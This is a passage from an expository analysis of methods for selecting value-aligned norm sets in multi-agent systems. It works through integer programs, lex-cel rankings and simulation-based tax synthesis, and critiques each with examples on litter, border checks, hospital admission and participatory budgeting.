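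When civility ranks above timeliness, their weights are 2 and 1 respectively, so the obligation to clean litter in one's way scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The next table adds the scores for the opposite ranking and for a tie, using the same formula.

| Norm | Promotes civility by | Promotes timeliness by | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first | Score, both equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
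| Oblige agents to clean litter in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Oblige agents to clean all litter | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Permit agents to kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When the ranking of values is reversed, the best norm is a permission to kick instead of a duty to clean up, as it should be if norms are chosen according to those values.

The ranking alone doesn't determine which norms to enact, because different weights can express the same ranking. Suppose civility ranks first and the decision maker chooses how much more it weighs. If it weighs less than 1.25 times as much as timeliness, all three norms have negative scores and she should enact none of them. Between 1.25 and 5 times, the duty to clean litter in one's way is best. Above 5 times, the duty to clean all litter scores higher. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that no single way of assigning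 weights is right for every case, and offer theirs as an example.

Their weights also give a high-ranking value only limited priority. When there are no ties, a norm that fully promotes the top value beats one that fully promotes all the others, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. But a norm that promotes the top value only by 0.4 scores 3.2, less than the 4 scored by a norm that fully promotes the second value. Ties reduce the priority further, because the formula adds up levels of the ranking rather than individual values. With one value at the top and three tied below it, the weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so a norm that fully promotes the three lower values beats one that fully promotes only the top value, by 3 to 2.

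### Finding the best sound set

The decision maker can't enact every norm with a positive score, because the set has to be sound. The 2023 method records two relations between norms, conflict and generalisation. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other regulates. Generalisation is transitive, so if a rule for all travellers covers a rule for foreigners, and that rule covers one for foreign students, then the first also covers the third. The 2018 version also ruled out selecting interchangeable norms together, or selecting all the special cases of a general norm.

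In the litter example, the permission to kick conflicts with both duties to clean up, and the duty to clean all litter generalises the duty to clean litter in one's way. The decision maker can therefore adopt at most one of the three norms.

With more norms she needs a systematic search. Serramia and colleagues use a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is either 0 or 1. Each candidate norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the norm is selected and 0 if not. The program is

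maximise Σ xᵢ × va({nᵢ})

subject to

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that conflict;
- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in which one norm generalises the other.

Selecting both norms of such a pair would make their variables add up to 2, which breaks the constraint. For litter with civility first, the program maximises 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ − x₃, where the variables follow the order of the norms in the table and each pair of variables may add up to at most 1. The solution is x₁ = 1 and the rest 0. With timeliness first, the objective becomes −0.6x₁ − 1.5x₂ + x₃, and the solution is x₃ = 1 and the rest 0. Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi accept programs of this form directly.

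If civility and timeliness rank equally, permitting agents to kick litter scores 0, the same as enacting nothing, so the program could select either. Serramia Amoros adds a constraint that sets xᵢ to 0 for every norm whose score is zero or negative, which leaves litter unregulated in this case. The constraint only affects norms that score exactly zero. Dropping a norm with a negative score always raises the total and never creates a conflict, so the program would reject those anyway.

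One advantage of adding up the scores is that replacing a norm in the set with a higher-scoring one always improves the set. Serramia and colleagues proved this property, called responsiveness, in 2018. The drawbacks are that enough minor norms can together outscore a single excellent one, and that a norm contributes the same amount whatever other norms are in force. For example, a duty to clean would count in full even alongside a ban on dropping litter, which would leave agents with less to clean up.

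The result also depends heavily on which norms the decision maker thought of. By the linear formula, prohibiting agents from kicking litter aside would promote civility by 1 and demote timeliness by 1. With civility ranked first, the prohibition would score 1, more than three times the score of the winning norm. It is also compatible with the duty to clean litter in one's way, and the pair would score 1.3. The program missed the prohibition only because it wasn't on the list of candidates. The method takes that list as given and doesn't warn the decision maker when a good norm is missing.

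The 2018 program used two other criteria alongside values. One was how many of the proposed norms the selected set represents, counting a general norm as representing the norms it covers. The other was what the norms cost to introduce and enforce, within a fixed budget. The decision maker gives the three criteria weights that add up to 1. The program makes the criteria comparable by dividing each by a reference amount. For values, this amount is the sum of all the candidates' value scores, which works if the sum is positive. In the litter example with civility first, the three scores add up to −0.7. Dividing by a negative number reverses their order, so permitting agents to kick litter would score highest. The 2023 version uses only values and does not need this division.

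### How long does the selection take?

A list of n candidate norms has 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to check one by one even for a hundred norms. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two joined by a line. Any such network can be rewritten as a norm selection problem by turning each point into a norm and each line into a conflict between two norms. Every norm represents one unit and costs one unit, and the budget is large enough for all of them. A sound norm set is then a group of points with no lines between them, and the best one is the largest such group. A fast method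 for selecting norms would therefore also find the largest independent set quickly.

This proof covers the version of the problem that includes representation and cost but not values. Serramia Amoros later gave the corresponding proof for values by considering the special case in which every norm has the same value alignment. In that case, the best set is again the largest one without conflicts.

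NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the researchers also measured how long a solver takes on artificial problems. They generated problems of about 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms, with ten arrangements of general and special norms, three levels of conflict and three budgets. None of the problems included values. They ran 100 problems for each combination, 27,000 in total, on an ordinary desktop processor. The hardest kinds of problem took on average up to 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000.

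The structure of the problem affected solving time much more than the budget did. Problems with many generalisations and few conflicts were easy, because a solver that selects a general norm can immediately discard all the more specific norms below it. Problems with no generalisations were the hardest.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers then added values to problems of this hardest kind and varied how the norms' support was spread over those values. In one series, they fixed the share of norms that supported the most preferred values. The table gives median solving times in seconds for some of these arrangements.

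| How norms relate to values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199 |
| Random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227 |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.67 | 6.37 | 191 |
| 50% do | 1.67 | 6.36 | 192 |
| 80% do | 1.68 | 6.28 | 222 |

Random values made the largest problems about 14 per cent slower to solve. When at least half the norms supported only the least preferred values, the solver was slightly faster than with no values at all, because it could discard the weak norms early. Considering values therefore adds very little computing time. However, these runs were a fairly easy test, because every norm that related to a value supported it fully. They included no norms like the duty to clean up, which promotes one value but demotes another.

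For his thesis, Serramia Amoros ran harder tests in which norms could promote or demote values to any degree. He first generated 10,000 problems with 500 norms each, varying how many pairs of norms were related and how many of those relations were conflicts. The solver finished the vast majority in under a second. In most of the slow problems, about a tenth of all pairs were related and most of those relations were conflicts. Problems with fewer relations were faster because the solver had little to check, and problems with more were faster because few sound sets were left to compare.

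In a second experiment he increased the number of norms. Problems of medium difficulty with 5,000 norms took less than a minute, but the time for hard problems grew exponentially, and those with more than 3,000 norms exceeded his one-hour limit. The 2018 figure of 280 seconds therefore depends partly on how the researchers generated their problems. Still, few legislators face 3,000 proposals at once. In 2018 Serramia and colleagues had in mind the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law in 11 consultations by November 2017. Problems of that size should usually be manageable.

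All these tests measure how long a solver takes to find the highest-scoring set of norms. They don't show whether the selected norms are good, or whether the people living under them would recognise their own values in them. The norms in the tests have no content, only random relations and scores.

For a real legislature, running the solver would also be the smallest part of the work. With 1,411 proposals, there are nearly a million pairs that might conflict. If each proposal regulates a different action and the society has ten values, someone has to supply more than 28,000 judgements of praiseworthiness. Serramia and colleagues planned to automate the discovery of relations between norms, which would remove some of this work, but the judgements are harder to automate. Serramia Amoros calls it a strong assumption that a decision maker knows enough to put numbers on them.

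### Values that the decision maker cannot compare

In the 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues, the decision maker could leave two values incomparable, meaning that she couldn't say which mattered more or whether they mattered equally. This is realistic, but the method still needed a number for each value. Each value's weight was a random number between 0 and 1 plus the weights of the values immediately below it in the order. If two values ranked equally, the program first placed one above the other at random. This was meant to prevent ties between sets of values. Serramia and colleagues recognised that chance determines which of two incomparable values gets the larger weight.

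To see how much this matters in the litter example, suppose the weights come from the 2018 method, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the rest stays the same. The thresholds given earlier (1, 1.25 and 5 times the weight of timeliness) then give the probability of each outcome.

| Selected norm | Civility above timeliness | The two incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit agents to kick litter aside | 0% | 50% |
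| None | 12.5% | 10% |
| Oblige agents to clean litter in their way | 75% | 30% |
| Oblige agents to clean all litter | 12.5% | 10% |

A decision maker who can't compare the two values has a 50 per cent chance of getting a permission to kick litter and a 40 per cent chance of getting some duty to clean it up. She would see only one result per run, and it would look like the best answer, but another run might give the opposite norm. Even when she puts civility first, one run in four gives something other than the most likely norm, with the same ranking and judgements.

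Tossing a coin can be a fair way to settle a tie, partly because everyone knows the result is random. Here the randomness is harder to see because it enters through the weights, several steps before the result. The program would be more transparent if it drew the weights many times and reported how often each norm set wins, as in the table, or if it reported that the answer depends on a comparison the decision maker has not made.

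Serramia and colleagues removed the random numbers in the 2023 version, so equal values now get equal weights and the same input always gives the same scores. Like the 2020 border paper, this version requires a complete ranking because, they explain, an incomplete one would force them to make arbitrary assumptions about unrelated values. A decision maker who can't compare two values therefore has to rank them as if she could. Even calling them equal commits her to trading one off against the other at a fixed rate.

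### Good deeds that turn into duties

Some actions, such as giving money to charity, are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Philosophers call them supererogatory. In the litter example, cleaning up is supererogatory with respect to civility, because doing it has a value of 0.8 and skipping it has a value of 0. But the linear formula gives the obligation to clean a positive score for civility, so the method makes cleaning compulsory when civility ranks first.

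This contradicts a principle Serramia and colleagues take from the ethics literature, that an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to do and bad to skip, while a permission only requires the action to be good to do. By this standard, permitting people to clean up promotes civility, but obliging them to do so does not.

The fault is general, because in the linear formula a permission always scores ε times as much as an obligation to do the same thing, for every value and therefore in total. If the total is positive, the obligation scores at least as high as the permission, and strictly higher unless ε is 1. If the total is negative, the program would reject both. So when both norms are candidates, the program can strictly prefer the permission only if the obligation conflicts with another norm worth having. A prohibition's score is the negative of the score of an obligation to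 do the same thing. A decision maker who listed every possible norm would therefore oblige or prohibit almost everything on which her values were not perfectly balanced.

She can avoid this by leaving the unwanted obligations off the list, as Serramia and colleagues do when they apply the method to survey data on divorce, where an obligation to divorce would be absurd. But then she is relying on her own common sense, rather than the formula, to rule those obligations out.

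Serramia Amoros had already proposed a correction in his 2021 thesis. When an action is good or neutral to do, and bad or neutral to skip, he multiplies the obligation's score by −α⁻(a), which measures how blameworthy it is to skip the action. The multiplier is 1 if skipping is wholly blameworthy, which leaves the score unchanged, and 0 if skipping is neutral, so the obligation scores 0 for that value. Permissions and prohibitions keep their old scores. The permission now scores higher than the obligation whenever skipping the action is less blameworthy than ε, so ε, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1, also marks the boundary between duties and good deeds.

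With this correction and ε at 0.5, the result of the litter example changes. When civility is ranked first, the duty to clean litter in one's way scores −0.5, because it still takes time but no longer gains anything for civility. The duty to clean all litter scores −1 and the permission to kick scores −0.5, so the program selects none of them. If the decision maker adds a permission to clean litter in one's way, it scores 0.15 and is selected. Serramia Amoros says that permissions of this kind should be read as recommendations, in answer to the objection that they are pointless because nobody would have stopped people from cleaning up anyway.

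The correction seems right, and surprisingly, the 2023 paper uses the linear formula without it. The thesis also shows how the method works with a better list of norms. In its version of the game, an agent can take litter to a bin, throw it aside, or throw it aside after checking that nobody is near. The candidate norms include permissions and obligations for all three actions and a prohibition on throwing litter aside.

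| Ranking | Selected norms | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civility first | Prohibit throwing litter aside; permit taking it to a bin | 0.85 |
| Both equal | Permit throwing it aside when nobody is near | 0.45 |
| Timeliness first | Oblige agents to throw it aside | 1.2 |

The result for civility depends on a questionable definition of conflict. Serramia Amoros treats two norms as incompatible if neither is a prohibition and an agent can't do both actions at once. This makes sense for two obligations, but two permissions leave the agent free to choose. Permitting agents either to use the bin or to throw litter aside when nobody is near would score 0.9, which is higher than the selected set's score. The program excludes this option only because of the definition.

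The result for timeliness is worse, because the chosen rule obliges agents to throw litter out of their way even when somebody is standing where it will land. The decision maker's judgements include the risk of hitting another person, but only as a loss of civility, which counts for half as much as timeliness in this ranking. If she had listed safety as a separate value and ranked it first, that risk could have led the program to reject the rule.

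## Can norms be selected from a ranking of values without numbers?

Adding up points can select norms that serve a lower-ranked value. In 2020 Serramia and colleagues pointed out this fault in their earlier method with the example of an airport border. Suppose the authority ranks free movement above safety, so that safety is worth 1 point and free movement 2. Free crossing scores 2. The passport check, the security check and the customs form for everyone score 1 each, and they can all be in force together, for a total of 3. The program therefore selects all three, even though the authority ranked free movement first.

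These points simplify the 2018 method, which used random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the 1s. If every number in that range is equally likely, the three checks are chosen in three runs out of four. The 2023 quantitative method also gives the two values weights of 2 and 1, so it can lead to the same choice.

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues describe the general problem as one of mediocre norms, which promote only less important values. Each scores a little, but enough of them together can outscore a norm that promotes the most important value. The alternative proposed in 2020 doesn't require the decision maker to supply any numbers. She specifies how the norms relate to each other, which values each norm promotes and how the values rank, and the method then ranks sets of norms in three steps.

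### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norms

The first step puts the norms that promote each value into a group and ranks the groups in the same order as the values. In the border example, the free movement group contains only free crossing, and the safety group contains the other six candidates. If free movement is the top-ranked value, its group also ranks first.

The second step turns this ranking of groups into a ranking of single norms, using a method called lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence. Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published it in 2019 as a way to rank individuals when one knows only how groups of them rank. For each norm, lex-cel counts how many groups at each level of the ranking contain it, and these counts form the norm's profile vector. It then compares two vectors lexicographically, starting with the counts at the top level and moving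 down a level only when the counts tie.

Lex-cel expects a ranking of all the possible sets of norms. Seven norms form 128 sets, and the authority has ranked only two of them, so the method puts the other 126 together on a bottom level. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 sets, which gives these vectors:

- free crossing: (1, 0, 63)
- each of the six safety norms: (0, 1, 63)

Free crossing comes first because 1 is greater than 0 in the first position, and the other six norms tie. The bottom level never affects the result, because every norm belongs to the same number of sets. Two norms with equal counts on all the other levels must therefore also have equal counts on the bottom level.

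The vectors are more informative when norms promote several values. Suppose safety ranks above privacy and speed, which tie. If we leave out the bottom level, a norm that promotes all three has the vector (1, 2), one that promotes only safety has (1, 0), and one that promotes both privacy and speed has (0, 2). The norm that promotes only safety ranks above the one that promotes both privacy and speed.

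Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti proved that lex-cel is the only method that meets four conditions:

- The names of the items make no difference.
- The comparison of two items depends only on where the groups containing one but not the other stand in the ranking.
- If two items tie and a group containing only the first moves up, the first item moves ahead.
- Once one item is strictly ahead of another, rearranging the groups on the lowest level can't change that.

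The last condition allows the border authority to leave 126 sets unranked. It also favors excellence, because a norm's appearances in the highest-ranked sets count before its other appearances.

### From single norms to norm sets

The third step, anti-lex-cel, works in the other direction, turning the ranking of norms into a ranking of sets of norms. It sorts the norms into levels, with tied norms on the same level, and counts how many norms from each level a set contains. It then compares the sets' counts lexicographically. When free movement is ranked first, the top level contains only free crossing and the second contains the six safety norms.

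| Norm set | Vector | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free crossing, identity card, security check | (1, 2) | No |
| Free crossing | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Identity card, security check, customs form for everyone | (0, 3) | Yes |
| Passport, security check, customs form for everyone | (0, 3) | Yes |

The first set has the best vector but contains conflicting norms. Free crossing alone is the best sound set, so the authority opens the border.

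Serramia and colleagues designed anti-lex-cel to satisfy two axioms. Order dominance requires that a single norm beat any set made up only of less preferred norms, however many there are. Size dominance requires that adding a norm to a set improve it. Size dominance depends on the assumption that every candidate norm does some good and no harm. It also makes the method favour more regulation, because the method adds any candidate that can join the set without making it unsound.

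### Why the program can still add up points

There are usually too many norm sets to rank one by one, so Serramia and colleagues express the ranking as a sum that a standard solver can maximise under the usual soundness constraints. Each norm on the lowest level gets a weight of 1. Each norm on a higher level gets a weight of 1 plus the total weight of all the norms on the levels below it. At the border, the six safety norms have a weight of 1 each, so free crossing gets 6 + 1 = 7 and the program maximises

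7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

where x₁ stands for free crossing and the other variables for the safety norms.

The weights reproduce the lexicographic order exactly. When two norm sets are compared, the highest level on which they contain different numbers of norms decides which set weighs more. The set with more norms on that level leads there by at least the weight of one norm, which is 1 more than the combined weight of all lower norms. It therefore has the greater total weight even if it contains none of the lower norms and the other set contains all of them.

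So the method does use numbers, but the program supplies them and they add no information to the ranking. At this border, any weight above 3 for free crossing would select the same norms as 7, because no sound set contains more than three of the checks.

These weights depend on the number of norms that serve lower-ranked values, whereas the earlier quantitative method counts only the values, giving each one a weight 1 more than the sum of the weights below it. If one value ranks below free movement and six norms serve that lower value, free movement gets a weight of 2 under the earlier rule and 7 under this one. *Value-aligned AI* attributes the mediocre-norm problem to the adding of utilities, but the formula above also adds. The problem arose because the earlier weights were too small for the number of norms that could serve a lesser value.

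Large problems need very large weights. With ten levels of 100 norms each, a norm on the top level needs a weight of 101⁹, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. The usual number format in solvers keeps only about 16 digits, so the lowest levels could be lost to rounding. It would be safer to find the largest possible number of top-level norms, fix that number, and then do the same for the next level.

### What each ranking selects at the border

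| Ranking | The program maximises | Selected norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free movement first | 7x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | Free crossing |
| Safety first | x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₇ | One document check, the security check and one customs form |
| Both equal | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | One document check, the security check and one customs form |

When safety ranks first, the paper reports two equally good sets of norms, one with the identity card and one with the passport. Its constraints allow six, because a customs form for foreigners only, or for locals only, can replace the form for everyone. All six sets contain three safety norms, so their vectors are the same. An authority that cares most about safety would presumably want everyone to fill in the form, but the method records only whether a norm promotes safety, not how much.

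The result is more awkward when free movement and safety matter equally. The method then selects only safety norms, because three of them are compatible and free movement has only one norm. Serramia and colleagues criticised their earlier method for favouring values that many norms support. The new method removes that bias between levels of the ranking but keeps it within a level. Someone drafting the list of norms could exploit this by splitting one rule into several, for example by listing separate security checks for passengers and for their bags.

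### Choosing other things by ranked features

The three steps also work for items other than norms. A 2021 generalisation, the dominant set selection problem, covers any choice of a set of items by their features, such as choosing students for a school that gives priority to poor neighbourhoods, or research teams for an award. The decision maker supplies the items, their features, a ranking of the features and a test of which sets are feasible. If the test consists of linear or quadratic constraints, such as a budget or a quota, a standard solver can handle it.

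One set dominates another if it wins the following comparison. Arrange the members of each set from best to worst, then compare the two best members, the two second-best, and so on. The first difference decides. If one set runs out of members before a difference appears, the longer set wins. Anti-lex-cel produces exactly this order, and it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Sets with a single member rank in the same order as their members.
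- Names make no difference.
- If a set is at least as good as another, adding members to it makes it strictly better.
- If a set is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains members that are worse than everything in the first set.

The general version also corrects a flaw in the first step. The 2020 method ranks groups of norms, and two values can have exactly the same group. If those values rank first and third, their shared group must rank both above and below the second value's group, so the two groups end up tied. The 2021 version avoids this by counting how many features each item has at each level.

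The framework requires each feature to belong to a single item, so it excludes criteria such as gender balance, which is a property of a whole committee.

The definition of dominance creates a further difficulty. Suppose an airport can afford either one expensive rule or two cheap ones. All three promote safety, its most important value, and the expensive rule also promotes comfort, its least important. The expensive rule therefore ranks above each of the cheap ones, and by itself it dominates the pair. The airport ends up with one safety rule instead of two because of its least important value. This result goes against the principle behind the method, and it arises because the method ranks individual norms before taking into account what a set achieves.

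### Degrees of support and harm

The 2020 method treats every norm as either promoting a value or not, and ignores demotion. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, removed both limits with a method called multi-criteria lex-cel. The decision maker describes the effect of each norm on each value with a label, such as strongly promotes, promotes, neutral, demotes or strongly demotes. The method then works as follows:

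1. For each level of the value ranking, it takes the number of values that the norm strongly promotes and subtracts the number that it strongly demotes. It does the same for the weaker labels.
2. It arranges the results in a profile, with the most important values first and, within each level, the strongest labels first.
3. It compares the profiles lexicographically to rank the norms.
4. It discards every norm that doesn't rank above an imaginary norm with no effect on any value, whose profile is all zeros.
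5. It applies anti-lex-cel to the remaining norms.

The paper uses rules for hospital admission to compare this method with the two earlier ones. The right to life, which includes the right to medical care, ranks above austerity (low spending). Each profile in the table lists a pair of figures for the right to life, then a pair for austerity. The last column shows scores from the 2018 method, calculated with weights of 1 and 0.5 and numerical estimates of each effect.

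| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Profile | Added score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit everyone | Strongly promotes | Strongly demotes | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Admit the young | Promotes | Demotes | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.6 |
| Refuse the elderly | Strongly demotes | Strongly promotes | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | −0.4 |
| Refuse everyone | Strongly demotes | Strongly promotes | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | −0.5 |

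(The paper prints −1.2 and −1.5 for the last two scores, apparently because of a slip in the signs, but the program rejects both norms either way.)

Each method selects different norms. Adding the scores selects a norm that admits the young, but no norm for the elderly. The 2020 method selects norms that admit the young and refuse the elderly. It accounts for admitting the young promoting the right to life and refusing the elderly promoting austerity, but it can't account for the harm that refusing the elderly does to the right to life. Multi-criteria lex-cel discards both refusals and admits everyone, which Serramia and colleagues regard as the expected answer.

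The 2020 method's alarming result is a strong reason not to use it when norms can do harm. The case against adding is weaker. Admitting the young scores 0.7 for the right to life and −0.2 for austerity, while admitting everyone scores 1 and −1. Admitting everyone therefore wins if the right to life weighs more than about 2.7 times as much as austerity. The example uses a ratio of 2, but a ratio of 3 fits the ranking just as well. The 2018 program draws its weights at random, so it would admit everyone in about three runs out of ten.

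Five labels are also rather coarse. Refusing everyone and refusing only the elderly have the same profile, although the first policy turns away far more patients. This doesn't matter while the right to life ranks first, because the method rejects both. If austerity ranked first, the two would tie for first place and the program could select either.

Serramia and colleagues also consider participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on public projects. They take ten projects from a process that Barcelona held in 2021 and imagine a budget of €2.5 million. If the city chose projects by votes until the money ran out, it would improve the Espanya Industrial park, a green space, and adapt a sports facility to include cricket. But only about 4 per cent of citizens took part, so the researchers suppose that the city instead ranks the projects by subject area, using the preferences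 of the whole population. In their hypothetical ranking, green spaces come first, followed by calmer streets, culture, mobility, monuments and sport.

The paper ranks single projects but does not go on to choose which ones to fund. Applying anti-lex-cel with the same budget would fund all four green projects, both street projects, the culture project and the monument, for a total of €2.215 million. The cricket facility and a €1.1 million bike lane would not be funded. The result is reasonable, but the ranking treats a €50,000 path and an €850,000 park as equally good green projects.

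### When is it better to add?

Serramia and colleagues prefer the qualitative method for two main reasons. First, numerical degrees of support are hard to find and can bias the result, while labels are easier to supply. A policy maker can probably say that a passport check promotes safety, but would struggle to defend a figure of 0.6 rather than 0.7. Second, the qualitative method prevents many mediocre norms from together outweighing a few better ones.

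The first reason is a good one when the numbers would be guesses. In the hospital example, a small change in the estimates for admitting the young would change which norm is selected. Choosing between the labels "promotes" and "strongly promotes" also requires judgement and can decide the result, but labels don't suggest more precision than the decision maker has.

The second reason relies on more information than a ranking contains. The border authority said that free movement matters more than safety, but not whether one norm for free movement matters more than three for safety. A reasonable person could accept the first claim and reject the second. The earlier method assumed a ratio of 2 to 1. The qualitative method gives the higher-ranked value absolute priority, so free crossing would beat even 3,000 safety checks. This is also a substantial assumption about how values trade off, although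 the decision maker never has to write it down.

Absolute priority has harsher effects once norms can do harm. In a ranking of ten values, multi-criteria lex-cel places a norm that mildly promotes the top value above the neutral norm, even if it strongly demotes the other nine. It also discards any norm that mildly demotes the top value, even one that strongly promotes all the rest. At a border where free movement comes first, a quick look at each passport would be unacceptable if it slowed travellers at all, no matter how many crimes it prevented. Among equally ranked values, stronger effects take the same absolute priority, so strong support for one value outweighs moderate harm to any number of others. Serramia and colleagues deliberately rule out compensation between labels of different strengths, but they accept that whether to do so depends on the application.

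Calling the selected set "most value-aligned" can hide these assumptions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of how researchers define AI value alignment, says the 2020 definition seems far removed from others in the literature because it focuses on preferences among norms. In the 2020 paper, "most value-aligned" means only that a set ranks first among the sound sets that the listed candidates allow. The set may still serve the society's values poorly or be only slightly better than the next one.

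The qualitative method is better when the top value should have priority over everything below it. A right not to be tortured is a plausible example, since few people think any amount of convenience could outweigh it. The method also suits a decision maker who knows her ranking but has no sound basis for numbers, provided she checks whether she would accept the trade-offs it implies.

Adding is better when the values are close in importance and the effects are at least roughly measurable. With road rules, for example, a small delay for many drivers and a small reduction in injuries both matter, and a sensible authority will trade one against the other. Its weights may be rough, but it can vary them and see whether the selected norms change. The qualitative method cannot represent one value as only somewhat more important than another. If the border authority ranks free movement first, no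 number of checks can outweigh it, and if it ranks the two values equally, two checks are enough. An authority that would give up free crossing for three good checks but not for two needs numbers to express that preference.

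## How can a norm be judged by what happens when agents follow it?

The methods described so far ask a decision maker to say which values a norm serves before anyone lives under it. This is manageable for a passport check, which most people can see has something to do with safety. It is harder for a tax code, because nobody can tell from the rates alone whether taxing the second-richest fifth of a population at 35 per cent serves equality better than taxing it at 27 per cent. The answer depends on who pays, who evades and where the money goes. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) proposed modelling how a society changes under a norm and checking whether it moves towards states that a given value favours.

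### Values as preferences between states

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and define a value as a preference between states. The number Prf(s, s′), from −1 to 1, measures how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s based on that value. For example, someone who values gender equality prefers a state in which men and women earn the same to one in which women earn less.

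A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, payday takes a worker from having x to having x plus her salary. Under a 20 per cent income tax, it takes her to x plus 0.8 times her salary. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over every step of every path (sequence of steps) that is possible under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf(s, s′) / total number of steps

A positive score means the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers, and a negative score means the opposite. Two norms can be compared by subtracting one score from the other, a method *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also uses.

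A game with four possible outcomes per round has more than a million paths after ten rounds, so Sierra and colleagues average over a random sample of paths of fixed length. They also treat all steps as equally likely, though they concede that real agents do not choose this way.

### A small example

Sierra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma as their test case, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they gain 6 each, and if both defect, they gain 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. A state is the pair (x, y) of the players' accumulated gains. They compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from a gain of 3.

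One of their measures of inequality is |x − y| / max{x, y}. An agent who values equality prefers a new state to the current one by the amount this measure falls. Suppose both players cooperated in the first round. In the second round, the first player cooperates again and the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The table gives scores for the second round only.

| Norm | After round one | If the second player cooperates | If he defects | Alignment |
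| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | (6, 6) | (12, 12), no change | (6, 15), −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (6, 6), no change | (3, 7), −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Flat tax | (4, 4) | (8, 8), no change | (4, 10), −0.60 | −0.30 |

All the scores are negative because the players start out equal, so any change is for the worse. The incremental tax does the least harm. The flat tax ties with no tax because it shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues found the same order when they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, provided that one player always made the same move and the other chose at random.

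The ranking of the norms depends on how the agent defines equality. Sierra and colleagues tried four formulas. Three combine the agent's own gain with other factors, and the fourth counts only that gain, so it hardly measures equality. By the fourth formula, an agent who always cooperates and faces a random opponent does best with no tax and worst with the incremental tax.

The result in this example also depends heavily on how the simulated players behave. Under the incremental tax, the players keep 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so cooperation no longer has a joint benefit. Real players might well stop cooperating, but the simulated ones choose at random or repeat a fixed move. Montes and Sierra (2020) studied the same game and defined value equilibria and value optimality, modelled on the Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality of game theory.

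### Searching for the best tax rates

Once a computer can score a norm by simulation, it can also search for norms that score well. Montes and Sierra developed a method for this in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and extended it in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). The designer writes the norms but leaves the numbers blank, and the program fills them in.

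Their example is a society of 200 agents whose starting wealth is random, between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax and the other 190 always pay. In each round the agents fall into five wealth groups of 40, and four norms apply:

- The first sets the tax rate on each group's wealth.
- The second sets each group's share of the common fund, which has grown by 5 per cent and which the members of the group split equally.
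- The third sets the chance of catching an evader, up to one half.
- The fourth sets the surcharge that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

This makes twelve numbers to choose. Montes and Sierra measure each value in the society's final state, after ten rounds. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to 1 when one person has everything. Fairness, which means that evaders should end up poor, is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. To promote both values at once, they multiply the two measures and make the product negative if both are negative.

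Montes and Sierra look only at the final state, while Sierra and colleagues average over all the steps. The two approaches agree when a preference is defined as the change in a score, as in the example above, because the changes along a path add up to the difference between the last state and the first. Sierra and colleagues also use the preferences of individual agents, whereas Montes and Sierra take the view of a tax authority that can see everyone's wealth.

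They search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

1. Create 100 norm sets with random numbers in the blanks.
2. Score each one by running the society 500 times and averaging the results.
3. Draw two sets at random and keep the better one as a parent, then choose a second parent in the same way.
4. Blend the parents' numbers to make two new sets, and repeat until there is a new generation.
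5. Replace the five worst new sets with the five best old ones.
6. Stop when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in all.

| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
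| Chance of catching an evader (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 |
| Surcharge (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 |
| Alignment at the start | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Alignment reached | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

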